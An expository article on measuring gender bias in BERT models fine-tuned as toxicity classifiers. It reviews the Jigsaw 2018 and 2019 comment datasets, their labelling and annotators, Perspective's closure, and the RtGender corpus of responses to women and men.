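# Gender Bias in BERT Models Fine-Tuned on the Jigsaw and RtGender Datasets

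## Why toxicity classifiers are used to look for gender bias

A language model has a gender bias when it represents or handles text about women and text about men differently when gender should make no difference. Much of the research on this concerns BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, and one question is whether further training on online comments makes its bias worse. Babaeianjelodar, Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora* (2020), using two collections of comments that they called "more extreme corpora". One comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, and contains comments that people rated for toxicity. The other, RtGender, comes from Stanford University and records the gender of the person each comment replies to.

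Borkan, Dixon and their colleagues at Jigsaw define toxicity in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) as language rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Websites want these programs because paying people to check every comment costs too much. Binns, Veale and colleagues mention in *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) that the New York Times was already moderating comments with Perspective, the classifier that Jigsaw offered to other sites.

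### From language model to toxicity classifier

BERT becomes a toxicity classifier in two stages, and only the second involves toxicity. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the first stage, pre-training, in *BERT*. They used about 3.3 billion words of English, 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and the rest from books. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence really followed another. Neither task needs human labels, because the answers come from the text.

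To make these predictions, BERT turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two published versions. Twelve layers then adjust the vector based on the surrounding tokens, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues give the example of "my grandfather" and "grandfather clause". Any pattern in the training text, such as "nurse" often appearing near "she", can affect these numbers.

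BERT also places a special marker at the start of every text and computes a vector for it. For classification, Devlin and colleagues add a single new layer on top of that vector, a table of weights with one row of 768 numbers for each label. Multiplying the vector by each row gives one number per label, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels, toxic and not toxic, the new layer has 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million in the rest of the model.

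Fine-tuning is the second stage of training. The developer feeds in comments that people have already labelled, compares the model's output with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Devlin and colleagues adjust all the weights, both those from the first stage and those newly added. Training on comments therefore also moves the vectors for words like "she" and "engineer", so it makes sense to ask whether fine-tuning makes those vectors more gendered. Fine-tuning also takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can be reproduced in an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, or in a few hours on a graphics card.

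*Detoxify* is a readily available toxicity classifier. For one version, Hanu fine-tuned the smaller BERT on Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a 2018 competition. This version gives each comment six scores: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.

A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. The choice is partly arbitrary. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), which uses Detoxify to check text written by other language models, counts a text as toxic if its highest score exceeds 0.5. A website could set a higher threshold, or use the scores without one to sort comments for human review. Borkan and colleagues warn that moving the threshold can drastically change how biased a classifier looks.

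### What makes toxicity a useful test

People who abuse women, gay people or Muslims online often name the group they are attacking. The names therefore appear often in comments labelled toxic, and a classifier can lower its error by treating them as evidence of abuse. Borkan and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency of machine learning to settle on the simplest association that predicts the labels. Hanu similarly warns that a comment containing swear words will probably be classified as toxic even if the commenter was joking or being self-deprecating.

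The way researchers gather the data can make this worse. Harmful posts are rare, so a random sample contains very few to learn from. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites one estimate that they make up no more than 3% of tweets. Many dataset builders therefore search for hateful keywords or for topics that often turn abusive. This gives them more abuse per thousand posts, but also a sample in which certain words hardly ever appear innocently.

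Jigsaw's slides for a talk at Data Council give toxicity scores for three harmless sentences. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, a plain statement that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a dictionary-style definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. A site that removed comments scoring above 0.5 would remove the first two.

Toxicity classifiers are also useful for studying bias because the right answer is often obvious. "She is happy" and "he is happy" are equally harmless, so if a classifier scores them differently, researchers can tell it has made a mistake without a theory of fairness. Comparing a model's output on a text with its output on the same text with the gendered words swapped is called a counterfactual test. It doesn't require information about who wrote the comment, which researchers usually don't have.

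Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, point out that a toxicity classifier's false positives (harmless comments flagged as toxic) can systematically censor what one group writes or what others write about it, while its false negatives (toxic comments it misses) leave the group exposed to abuse. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, collect real cases of both kinds of harm. Black activists have reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism, and the game developer Zoe Quinn had to leave home after harassers posted Quinn's address on Twitter.

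These classifiers have since also been used to evaluate newer language models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) uses Perspective to score what 22 language models write in response to prompts about gender, and cautions that toxicity classifiers can themselves be sensitive to gender. If a classifier's score changes because a text contains the word "woman", some of the bias it appears to find in a language model will come from the classifier.

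### The first measurements

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to statements like "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They counted how often 51 identity terms appeared. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and "queer" appeared in 0.30% of toxic comments but only 0.06% overall.

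To see how this affected a classifier, they filled sentence templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]" with the identity terms. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then trained three versions of the same convolutional neural network, an older design than BERT that detects short runs of words. The first was trained on only the original comments. The second added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the overused terms also appeared in non-toxic text. The third, a control, added 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

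Dixon and colleagues measured the gap between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total was 74.13 for the original version, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the version with the chosen passages. (Fifty-one gaps between rates cannot add up to 74, so the total presumably covers all ten times they trained each version. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.) Adding the chosen passages barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.960 to 0.959.

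The control makes this result convincing. Adding more data alone did not help, but adding a few thousand non-toxic uses of the affected words did, which is strong evidence that the imbalance caused much of the bias. The result provides little evidence about gender, however, because the published word counts have no row for "woman", "man", "female" or "male". They do include "feminist", but it appeared in 0.05% of toxic comments and 0.05% of all comments, so it showed no imbalance.

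Dixon and colleagues also distinguished unintended bias, a property of the model, from unfairness, which depends on how the model is used. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, it disadvantages people who write about gay life. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first, those comments may be published sooner than everyone else's. If the site publishes all the comments together after review, the bias may not harm any commenter.

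Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied the template method to gender. They trained three kinds of neural network: a convolutional network, a GRU, which is a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word, and a GRU with an attention mechanism that gives some words more weight than others. They did not use BERT, which came out two months after their paper. The training data came from two sets of tweets. One had about 18,000 tweets labeled for sexism, which its collectors had found by searching for terms like "feminazi". The other had 60,000 labeled for abuse in general. To test the networks, they generated 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in a gendered word.

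Classifiers trained on the sexism tweets flagged harmless sentences such as "You are a good woman" as sexist. In every experiment, they were more likely to wrongly flag sentences about women than the same sentences about men. The gap in false positive rates ranged from 13.6 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the network and its initial word vectors. Testing only on held-out tweets would have missed this. The convolutional network with standard word vectors had an AUC of 0.906 on those tweets but 0.635 on the generated sentences.

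On the general abuse tweets, the gaps almost vanished, with none larger than 0.045. Park and colleagues credit that dataset's larger size, its balance and the more systematic way it was collected. A simpler reason may be that sexist tweets are mostly about women, so in a dataset built to capture sexism the word "woman" predicts the label, and a classifier learns to rely on it. Whatever the reason, the choice of training data mattered far more than anything else Park and colleagues varied, and training on general abuse did not automatically produce a gender-biased classifier.

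Two smaller results are relevant to BERT. First, networks that started from pre-trained word vectors tended to have wider gaps than networks that started from random ones. With the plain GRU, the false positive gap rose from 0.136 to 0.254 when Park and colleagues used word2vec, a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News. This fits the idea of bias transfer, in which bias from pre-training carries over into the finished classifier. But the GRU with random vectors scored only 0.536 on the generated sentences, barely better than chance, so its smaller gap may just mean that it was not picking up much. Second, networks that single out particular words, for instance through attention, tended to have larger false positive gaps. This is only a reason to test BERT, which consists largely of attention layers.

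Park and colleagues then tried three remedies on the sexism classifiers. They replaced the word vectors with a "debiased" set from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. They added copies of the training tweets with the gendered words swapped, so that gender no longer predicted the label. And they trained the network on the general abuse tweets before fine-tuning it on the sexism tweets. The three remedies differed in how well they worked on the plain GRU.

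| Remedy (Park and colleagues, GRU) | False negative gap | False positive gap | AUC, generated sentences | AUC, original tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | 0.254 | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Debiased vectors | 0.274 | 0.270 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| Gender swap | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Debiased vectors and gender swap | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| General abuse tweets first | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.761 | 0.874 |
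| All three | 0.081 | 0.059 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Combining debiased vectors with gender swap cut the two gaps by 98% and 89%, and nearly all of that reduction came from the swap. Debiased vectors alone did little, and the false positive gap even rose slightly. With the combination, the gaps almost closed, but the classifier still performed poorly on the generated sentences, with an AUC of only 0.667 (fourth column). Applying all three remedies left somewhat wider gaps but made the classifier far more accurate on those sentences, though less accurate on the original tweets.

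Researchers still use gender swapping. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) develops a refined version and tests it on several models, including BERT.

### Whose gender?

Papers in this area use "gender" for several different things, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person a text is about, the person it speaks to, and the person speaking. Work on toxicity also has to distinguish the gender of the person under attack and that of the annotator who decides whether the comment is toxic.

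In an invented example, a female mayor posts a video of a speech, and a man replies, "My sister loved your speech, but your deputy is a clown and he should resign." A female annotator later marks the reply as toxic.

The comment mentions a woman (the sister) and a man (the deputy), who is the person attacked. The addressee (the mayor) is a woman and the author is a man, but the wording doesn't reveal either person's gender. The annotator is a woman. A researcher could correctly label the comment "female" or "male", depending on whose gender is being studied.

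Jigsaw's labels cover the identities mentioned in a comment, not those of its author or recipient, according to the slides from Data Council. RtGender's labels concern the addressee, and Babaeianjelodar and colleagues used the dataset to predict the original poster's gender from the replies. The person attacked needs separate labelling, because a comment can mention a woman kindly while insulting a man, as the example does. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled a test set of ten thousand tweets by hand, marking each as targeting a man, a woman or neither.

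These distinctions affect what classifiers can learn. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the gender of the person spoken about. It was 70% accurate on that task but only 44% accurate at predicting the addressee's gender. A classifier trained only on addressee gender reached just 49% on the addressee task, because it predicted "masculine" almost every time. Training on all three kinds of label together raised accuracy on that task to 78%, so the text does contain some information about the addressee's gender, but it is harder to extract.

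The annotator's gender is the least visible of the five in a finished dataset. Binns and colleagues studied it with 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten paid workers. Of all the workers, 28.6% said they were women and 55.6% men. Women gave slightly lower toxicity scores on average and agreed with each other a little less. Binns and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the women's and the men's ratings. Both kinds caught 42% to 43% of the comments that women considered toxic and 46% to 47% of those that men did. This small difference barely depended on whose ratings had trained the classifier.

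Gender may not be the most important thing about an annotator. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), 109 people labeled tweets for misogyny, and their political leaning, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how readily they tagged a tweet as hate speech. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) examines annotators and targets together and reports widespread biases that vary in strength with the target.

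### Measuring vectors and measuring decisions

Researchers can measure bias in a model like BERT intrinsically or extrinsically. An intrinsic measure examines the model's internal vectors without giving it a task, for example by checking whether "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". An extrinsic measure examines decisions, such as how often a finished classifier flags harmless comments about women compared with harmless comments about men. Park and colleagues measured bias extrinsically, but their debiased vectors were an intrinsic fix, based on the hope that less biased vectors would lead to less biased decisions. Many researchers shared that hope. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no earlier research confirming it, although about a third of papers on bias in language processing were about word vectors. The literature review in *Status Association Does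 Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes it as an established problem that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour stays the same.

Sentences like the 576 pairs of Park and colleagues test a finished classifier. The researcher runs the classifier on them and records its decisions, without training anything new. A probing classifier, by contrast, is a second classifier trained to predict some property of a set of texts from the internal vectors that a frozen model produces for them, as Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trains a new gender probe at each saved stage of BERT's pre-training and finds that from about the twentieth pass through the data, a simple linear probe can separate the genders well.

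Belinkov's main reservation about probes is that they cannot show whether the original model uses the information they find. BERT's vectors might encode gender clearly even if a toxicity classifier built on them does not use it. Some of a probe's success may also come from the probe itself, which can memorise its training examples. Fine-tuning BERT to predict gender from RtGender resembles probing, since both produce a program that predicts gender from text. But fine-tuning changes BERT's weights, which probing does not, so a high score after fine-tuning is little evidence of what BERT's vectors encoded beforehand.

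## What the Jigsaw data contain

"The Jigsaw dataset" can mean either of two collections of online comments that Jigsaw released for competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given set of data. The 2018 competition used comments from Wikipedia, and the 2019 competition used comments from news sites. Only the 2019 data include labels for the genders a comment mentions.

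### The 2018 and 2019 datasets

The 2018 comments come from Wikipedia's discussion pages. TensorFlow's copy has 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing. Each comment has six yes-or-no labels, the same six that Detoxify predicts, and "yes" means that a majority of the comment's annotators chose that label. The identity hate label doesn't specify which identity a comment attacks, so anyone studying gender in these comments has to search for words like "woman", much as Dixon and colleagues searched for their 51 identity terms.

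The 2019 comments come from Civil Comments, a plugin that ran the comment sections of about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. When Civil Comments shut down, it left the public comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw later had crowd workers label them. TensorFlow's copy has 1,804,874 comments for training and 194,640 for validation and testing, so some descriptions give the size as 1.8 million and others as 2 million. The seven labels are toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. Each label's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of annotators who chose it. For the competition, a comment counted as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*.

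| | 2018 dataset | 2019 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition | Toxic Comment Classification Challenge | Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification |
| Source | Wikipedia talk pages | Civil Comments (news sites) |
| Comments | 223,549 | 1,999,514 |
| Toxicity labels | Six, yes or no | Seven, each from 0 to 1 |
| Identity mentions | None | 24 identities, for about 450,000 comments |
| Licence | CC0 | CC0 |

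CC0 is a licence that gives up copyright, so anyone can copy, change and redistribute the comments and labels.

*Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya, 2022) relabels part of the 2019 dataset but mistakenly describes it as Wikipedia comments. A smaller multilingual Jigsaw dataset contains Wikipedia comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French, labelled only for toxicity.

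### Perspective is about to close

Besides online abuse, Jigsaw works on censorship and disinformation, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Jigsaw says it built the Perspective classifier with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service has been free since its launch in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

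Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but its last day of service is 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and says it is ending the service because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Perspective's closure is a bigger problem for studies that relied on its scores than for studies that used the datasets. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or examine Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the classifier without publishing a list of changes, so the same text could get a different score a year later. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went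 the other way. Nobody will be able to run such a check after December. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but the service can't score anything new. The two Kaggle datasets are fixed files, so anyone can still fine-tune BERT on them and compare results.

### How people labelled the comments

For the 2019 dataset, Borkan and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". An earlier project on Wikipedia comments, which Binns and colleagues studied, used five options, including two positive ones for comments that would make the reader want to stay in the discussion. The newer scale has no positive options, so a thoughtful comment and a dull one both get the label "Not Toxic".

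Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment has to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions required only one of the two, so a comment can be labeled toxic without meeting the definition. They also doubt that rudeness reliably drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time on the platform.

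Each label also depends on very few people. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) reports that most comments in the 2019 dataset had four or six annotators. Scores therefore cluster on a few values such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and a comment is labelled toxic if two of four annotators, or three of six, call it toxic. If 30% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, it has about a 35% chance of a toxic label with four annotators and about a 26% chance with six, even though most people would accept it.

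Crowd workers labelled identities in a separate task. Borkan and colleagues showed them a comment and asked, for example, "What genders are referenced in the comment?", with the options male, female, transgender and other gender. Similar questions covered sexual orientation, religion, race and disability. Human labelling takes more work than searching for a list of identity terms, but it catches phrases like "same-sex marriage" that the search would miss.

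Only about 450,000 comments got identity labels, and these were not a random sample. Most comments mention no identity, so Borkan and colleagues used models trained on earlier identity labels to preselect some that probably did. About one in eight of the labelled comments mentions women, but that share depends partly on this preselection, so it can't show how often people on news sites mention women. The models may also have selected obvious mentions more often than subtle ones.

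For the other three-quarters of the dataset, the identity columns are blank rather than zero. For example, the first training comment on the Hugging Face page includes the words "would you want your mother to read this", but its "female" column is blank because nobody was asked about identities in that comment. A researcher who replaced the blanks with zeros would record it as a comment that doesn't mention a woman.

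### Toxicity rates for women and men

Borkan and colleagues published the share of comments that are toxic for several identities. Multiplying each share by the number of comments for that identity gives the approximate number of toxic comments.

| Comments | Number | Percent toxic | Toxic comments (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | 144,390 |
| Mentioning men | 44,484 | 15.03% | 6,686 |
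| Mentioning women | 53,429 | 13.68% | 7,309 |
| Mentioning transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% | 532 |
| Mentioning heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% | 294 |
| Mentioning homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.38% | 3,121 |

Comments that mention men are 1.9 times as likely to be toxic as comments in general, and comments that mention women are 1.7 times as likely. A classifier trained on these data can therefore reduce its training error by giving higher scores to comments that mention either gender. Women and men may come up more often in arguments about politics, crime or divorce, so the association doesn't show that mentioning a gender makes people rude. The preselection could also have affected the rates, since the 8% covers all comments while the rates for men and women come only from comments with identity labels.

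The difference between women and men is much smaller. Comments that mention men are toxic more often, by 1.35 percentage points. More toxic comments mention women in total, but only because more of the labelled comments mention women. With this many comments, the difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is almost useless for prediction. Among comments that mention women or men, a classifier that gave the higher score to those that mention men would have an AUC of 0.514, barely better than guessing. This calculation treats the two groups as if they did not overlap.

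The overall rates give a classifier little basis for scoring "she is happy" as more toxic than "he is happy". In the sexism tweets that Park and colleagues used, by contrast, a mention of women was probably a strong clue to the label. The Jigsaw data are closer to their general abuse tweets, which produced almost no gender gap. But a classifier learns from individual words, and overall rates can hide differences between them. Some words for women might appear mostly in insults and others mostly in harmless comments.

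More than a quarter of the comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, about 3.5 times the overall rate. Dixon and colleagues found a larger imbalance for the word "gay" in Wikipedia comments. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted 868 comments containing "gay" in a version of the Wikipedia data and found that 57.4% of them were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The figures for the two datasets aren't strictly comparable, because one counts a word and the other counts mentions that annotators identified. But in both datasets, the toxicity label depends far more on whether a comment mentions gay people than on whether it mentions women rather than men.

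This makes it risky to combine gender and sexuality into one group, as some researchers do. *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules* (Bui and von der Wense, 2024) reports fairness results on the 2019 dataset for a group called "gender", and explains in a footnote that "gender & sexuality" would be a more descriptive name. Across the five identities in the table above, comments about homosexual people make up 10% of the mentions but 17% of the toxic ones. If a classifier treats the combined group unfairly, the cause may have nothing to do with women and men.

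### What the labels miss

A comment can mention a group without attacking it. Sahoo and colleagues give the example of a comment that calls Donald Trump the devil and accuses him of hating Black people, Hispanics, Muslims, gay people and Asians. In the 2019 dataset, a comment like this would have high values for several identities and probably a high toxicity score, but the labels wouldn't identify Trump as the target. The labels also don't identify the targets of the 7,309 toxic comments that mention women. Some attack women in general, some attack one woman for reasons unrelated to gender, and some attack a man and mention his wife.

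The identity attack label marks hostility towards people for who they are, but it doesn't record which identity is under attack. Sahoo and colleagues took comments with an identity attack score of at least 0.5 and had two annotators decide whether each was biased and against whom. Of the 5,409 comments in their final dataset, 4,325 were biased. Only 358 of those involved gender, while 2,202 involved race and 1,573 involved religion, with some comments counted in more than one category.

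That suggests outright attacks on women or men as a group are a small part of the 2019 dataset, but the count of 358 is probably too low. Sahoo and colleagues list feminists as a political target, so some hostility towards women may be counted under politics. They also started from comments that Jigsaw's annotators had recognised as attacks, which leaves out any sexism those annotators didn't notice or consider hostile.

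Sexist comments can be polite. For example, the invented comment "Women are far too kind to survive as chief executives" contains no insult or swear word, and many annotators would rate it as not toxic. A classifier trained on those ratings would learn to rate such comments the same way. *#ContextMatters* (2021), which used Perspective to look for abuse of women in politics, describes this as a significant limitation, since many everyday slights use positive language. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a comment is not sexist.

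TensorFlow also provides 50,529 comments from the 2019 Jigsaw data that annotators rated as explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive or not offensive. The annotators also marked types of hidden offence, such as sarcasm and microaggressions. The standard toxicity labels don't include these extra ratings. Since June 2022, the TensorFlow page has carried a warning about a possible problem with the quality of the extra data.

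The 2019 dataset also lacks information about who wrote the comments. Civil Comments removed the user IDs from its archive, so researchers can't tell whether two comments came from the same person. Whether a comment is biased can depend on who wrote it. Sahoo and colleagues describe a comment containing a racial slur that they would consider unbiased from an African American author and highly offensive from anyone else. Likewise, "we women are terrible at this" could be a woman's joke at her own expense or a man's parody, and the annotators had to guess which it was.

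Annotators also judged replies without seeing the comments they answered. "Typical woman" might be an insult or an affectionate response to a story about someone's grandmother. Jigsaw did show annotators the previous comment for a separate set of 9,969 comments, but that is only about 0.5% of the full dataset.

### Who the annotators were

If most annotators are men, their idea of what is offensive could shape the labels. The 2019 dataset records how many people rated each comment but not their gender, and its Hugging Face page still has "More Information Needed" under "Who are the annotators?". The best evidence about annotators' gender comes from the earlier Wikipedia project, whose annotators were mostly men.

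Binns and colleagues found statistically significant but very small differences there between women and men. Women's average score was 0.043 lower than men's on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.468 among women and 0.494 among men. Agreement was poor within each gender, so two women could easily disagree about a comment more than the average woman and the average man did. Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because it was easy to study, and say they did not intend to draw general conclusions about gender and offence.

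An average over all comments could also hide disagreement between men and women about comments on women. Such disagreement is the most likely way for a male majority of annotators to create a gender bias. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which used newer data, found that people outside the targeted group rated content about women as more toxic than women did. This is the same direction as in the Wikipedia project, and the opposite of the common worry that men overlook abuse of women. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also found that the annotator's gender partly explains polarised ratings in two other datasets. None of these findings show how the annotators of the 2019 dataset behaved.

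The most direct evidence about those comments comes from *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), which compared raters by race and LGBTQ identity but did not compare women with men. Three groups of Americans rated 25,500 comments from the 2019 dataset. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was neither. Each group gave every comment five ratings.

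The differences in toxicity ratings were small. The odds that the third group would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group and 0.986 times those of the African American group, and the second difference could be due to chance. The differences were larger for threats, with ratios of 0.820 and 0.714 respectively. The third group's average rating differed from either other group's by at least one point on about 12% of comments. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups agreed exactly.

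Goyal and colleagues take this as support for having people rate comments about their own community. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because each group had only five ratings. With so few, two random groups of similar people would also differ by a full point on some comments, and the study doesn't include that comparison. The disagreements also went in both directions about equally often, as they would if many were due to chance. The result does show that comments mentioning identities are harder to label consistently, and any measurement of gender bias depends on those comments.

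Racist beliefs can affect labels, as sexist attitudes did in the labels that Hettiachchi and colleagues studied. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Equal numbers of male and female annotators may therefore not be enough to balance the labels. In *Bias Discovery within Human Raters*, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues propose searching the individual ratings behind the Jigsaw labels for such patterns, which disappear once the ratings are averaged.

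### Learning from unreliable labels

Better labels would probably make classifiers more accurate but might not make them much fairer. Nanda and colleagues tested this with BERT and the 2019 dataset. No public dataset has separate good and bad labels, so they created the bad ones. They trained several BERT models on half of the comments, stopping early so that the models would make mistakes, and used them to label most of the other half. This gave 878,620 comments unreliable model labels and left 46,232 with their original human labels.

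Nanda and colleagues then compared ways of training a new BERT classifier on this mixture of human and model labels. Training on everything first and then fine-tuning on the human labels alone gave the highest AUC, about 0.949. Training only on the small set of human labels gave about 0.942, as did mixing all the labels without distinguishing them. When they repeated the experiment with better model labels, the advantage of fine-tuning over simple mixing shrank from 0.6 percentage points to 0.1.

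To measure bias, the researchers took pairs of harmless comments, one that mentioned an identity group and one that didn't, and checked which got the higher toxicity score. An unbiased classifier would score the comment with the mention higher half the time. Averaged over 13 groups, all of their classifiers did so about 68% of the time. The one trained only on human labels was the least biased, at 67.7%, but the most biased was only slightly higher, at 68.2%.

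Most of the bias was therefore present even without the unreliable labels, so it must come from the original comments and their human labels, or from BERT itself. Part of it may not be a mistake, because a comment that one annotator in four called toxic still counts as harmless, and comments that mention identities may include more of these borderline cases. The average covers race, religion and sexuality as well as gender, so it can't show whether BERT treated comments about women differently from comments about men.

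## What RtGender contains, and why it is not a toxicity dataset

RtGender's gender labels describe the person who received a comment, whereas the Jigsaw labels describe the comment itself. Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues (2018) created the corpus to study how people respond to women and men. They collected posts and talks by people whose gender they could establish, along with the comments others wrote in reply. Most earlier computational research had looked at how women and men write, or how people write about them.

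### Five sources

The comments come from the Facebook pages of members of the US Congress and of other public figures, such as actors, athletes and journalists. They also come from the website of TED, which publishes videos of talks by experts; Fitocracy, a social network for people who exercise; and Reddit, a site of forums on particular topics.

| Source | Setting | Men | Women | Posts or talks | Responses |
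|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | Broadcast | 306 | 96 | 399,037 | 13,866,507 |
| Facebook, public figures | Broadcast | 41 | 64 | 117,811 | 10,667,500 |
| TED | Broadcast | 1,071 | 349 | 1,671 | 190,425 |
| Fitocracy | Personal | 52,432 | 47,498 | 318,535 | 318,535 |
| Reddit | Personal | 19,010 | 11,116 | 1,453,512 | 1,453,512 |

RtGender has about 26.5 million responses, 93% of them from Facebook, so a random sample of the whole corpus would consist almost entirely of replies to politicians and public figures. Comments to public figures average 12 words, compared with 27 for politicians and 82 for TED speakers. Voigt and colleagues mention 412 members of Congress in their text, but the numbers in their table add up to 402.

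In the broadcast setting, as Voigt and colleagues call it, a few well-known people receive huge numbers of comments that they will probably never read. The average public figure in the corpus received about 100,000. In the personal setting, an ordinary user gets a reply from someone they may know and may answer. The average Fitocracy user received three comments.

Voigt and colleagues determined gender differently for each site. For Facebook, they took names from Wikipedia categories such as "American female tennis players" and accepted a page if the name matched exactly, Facebook had verified the page, and the page listed a gender. For TED, they reused labels from an earlier project and added the rest by hand, leaving out talks with more than one speaker. For Fitocracy, they used self-reported gender, which over 91% of users provide. For Reddit, they found users who displayed a tag such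 as "male" beside their name, which some forums allow, and then collected those users' posts from other forums, where the tag usually isn't visible.

They also tried to make sure that each comment was addressed to the poster. On Facebook they kept only comments directly under a post, and on Fitocracy and Reddit they kept only the first reply, because later ones often answer other commenters. They know much less about who wrote the replies. On Reddit they have the responder's gender for only 9.2% of the pairs, and on Facebook they published only first names.

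Unlike the Jigsaw data, RtGender is available only for non-commercial research, according to Voigt and colleagues' download page.

### How people respond to women and men

To find out how the responses differ, Voigt and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 15,032 pairs of a post and a response, about 2,600 to 3,900 from each source. The workers marked whether the response was about the content of the post, the person who posted it, both or neither. They also marked its tone as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. For TED talks, they saw a list of keywords instead of a post, which must have made it harder to judge what the response was about.

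Each task contained five pairs and paid 20 cents. In one pair, the researchers replaced the response with text whose correct label they knew, such as a random sentence from the New York Times, which a careful worker would mark as irrelevant. They threw out the 11.9% of tasks in which the worker failed this check.

Responses to women were more likely to be about the person (b = 0.20, p < 0.01) and to be emotive, meaning anything other than neutral (b = 0.17, p < 0.01). Here b is the gender difference in a regression that gives each source its own baseline. If the regressions were logistic, the odds of a response being about the person were about 22% higher for women, and the odds of it being emotive were about 19% higher. These differences are modest, and too small to detect reliably by reading a few dozen comments.

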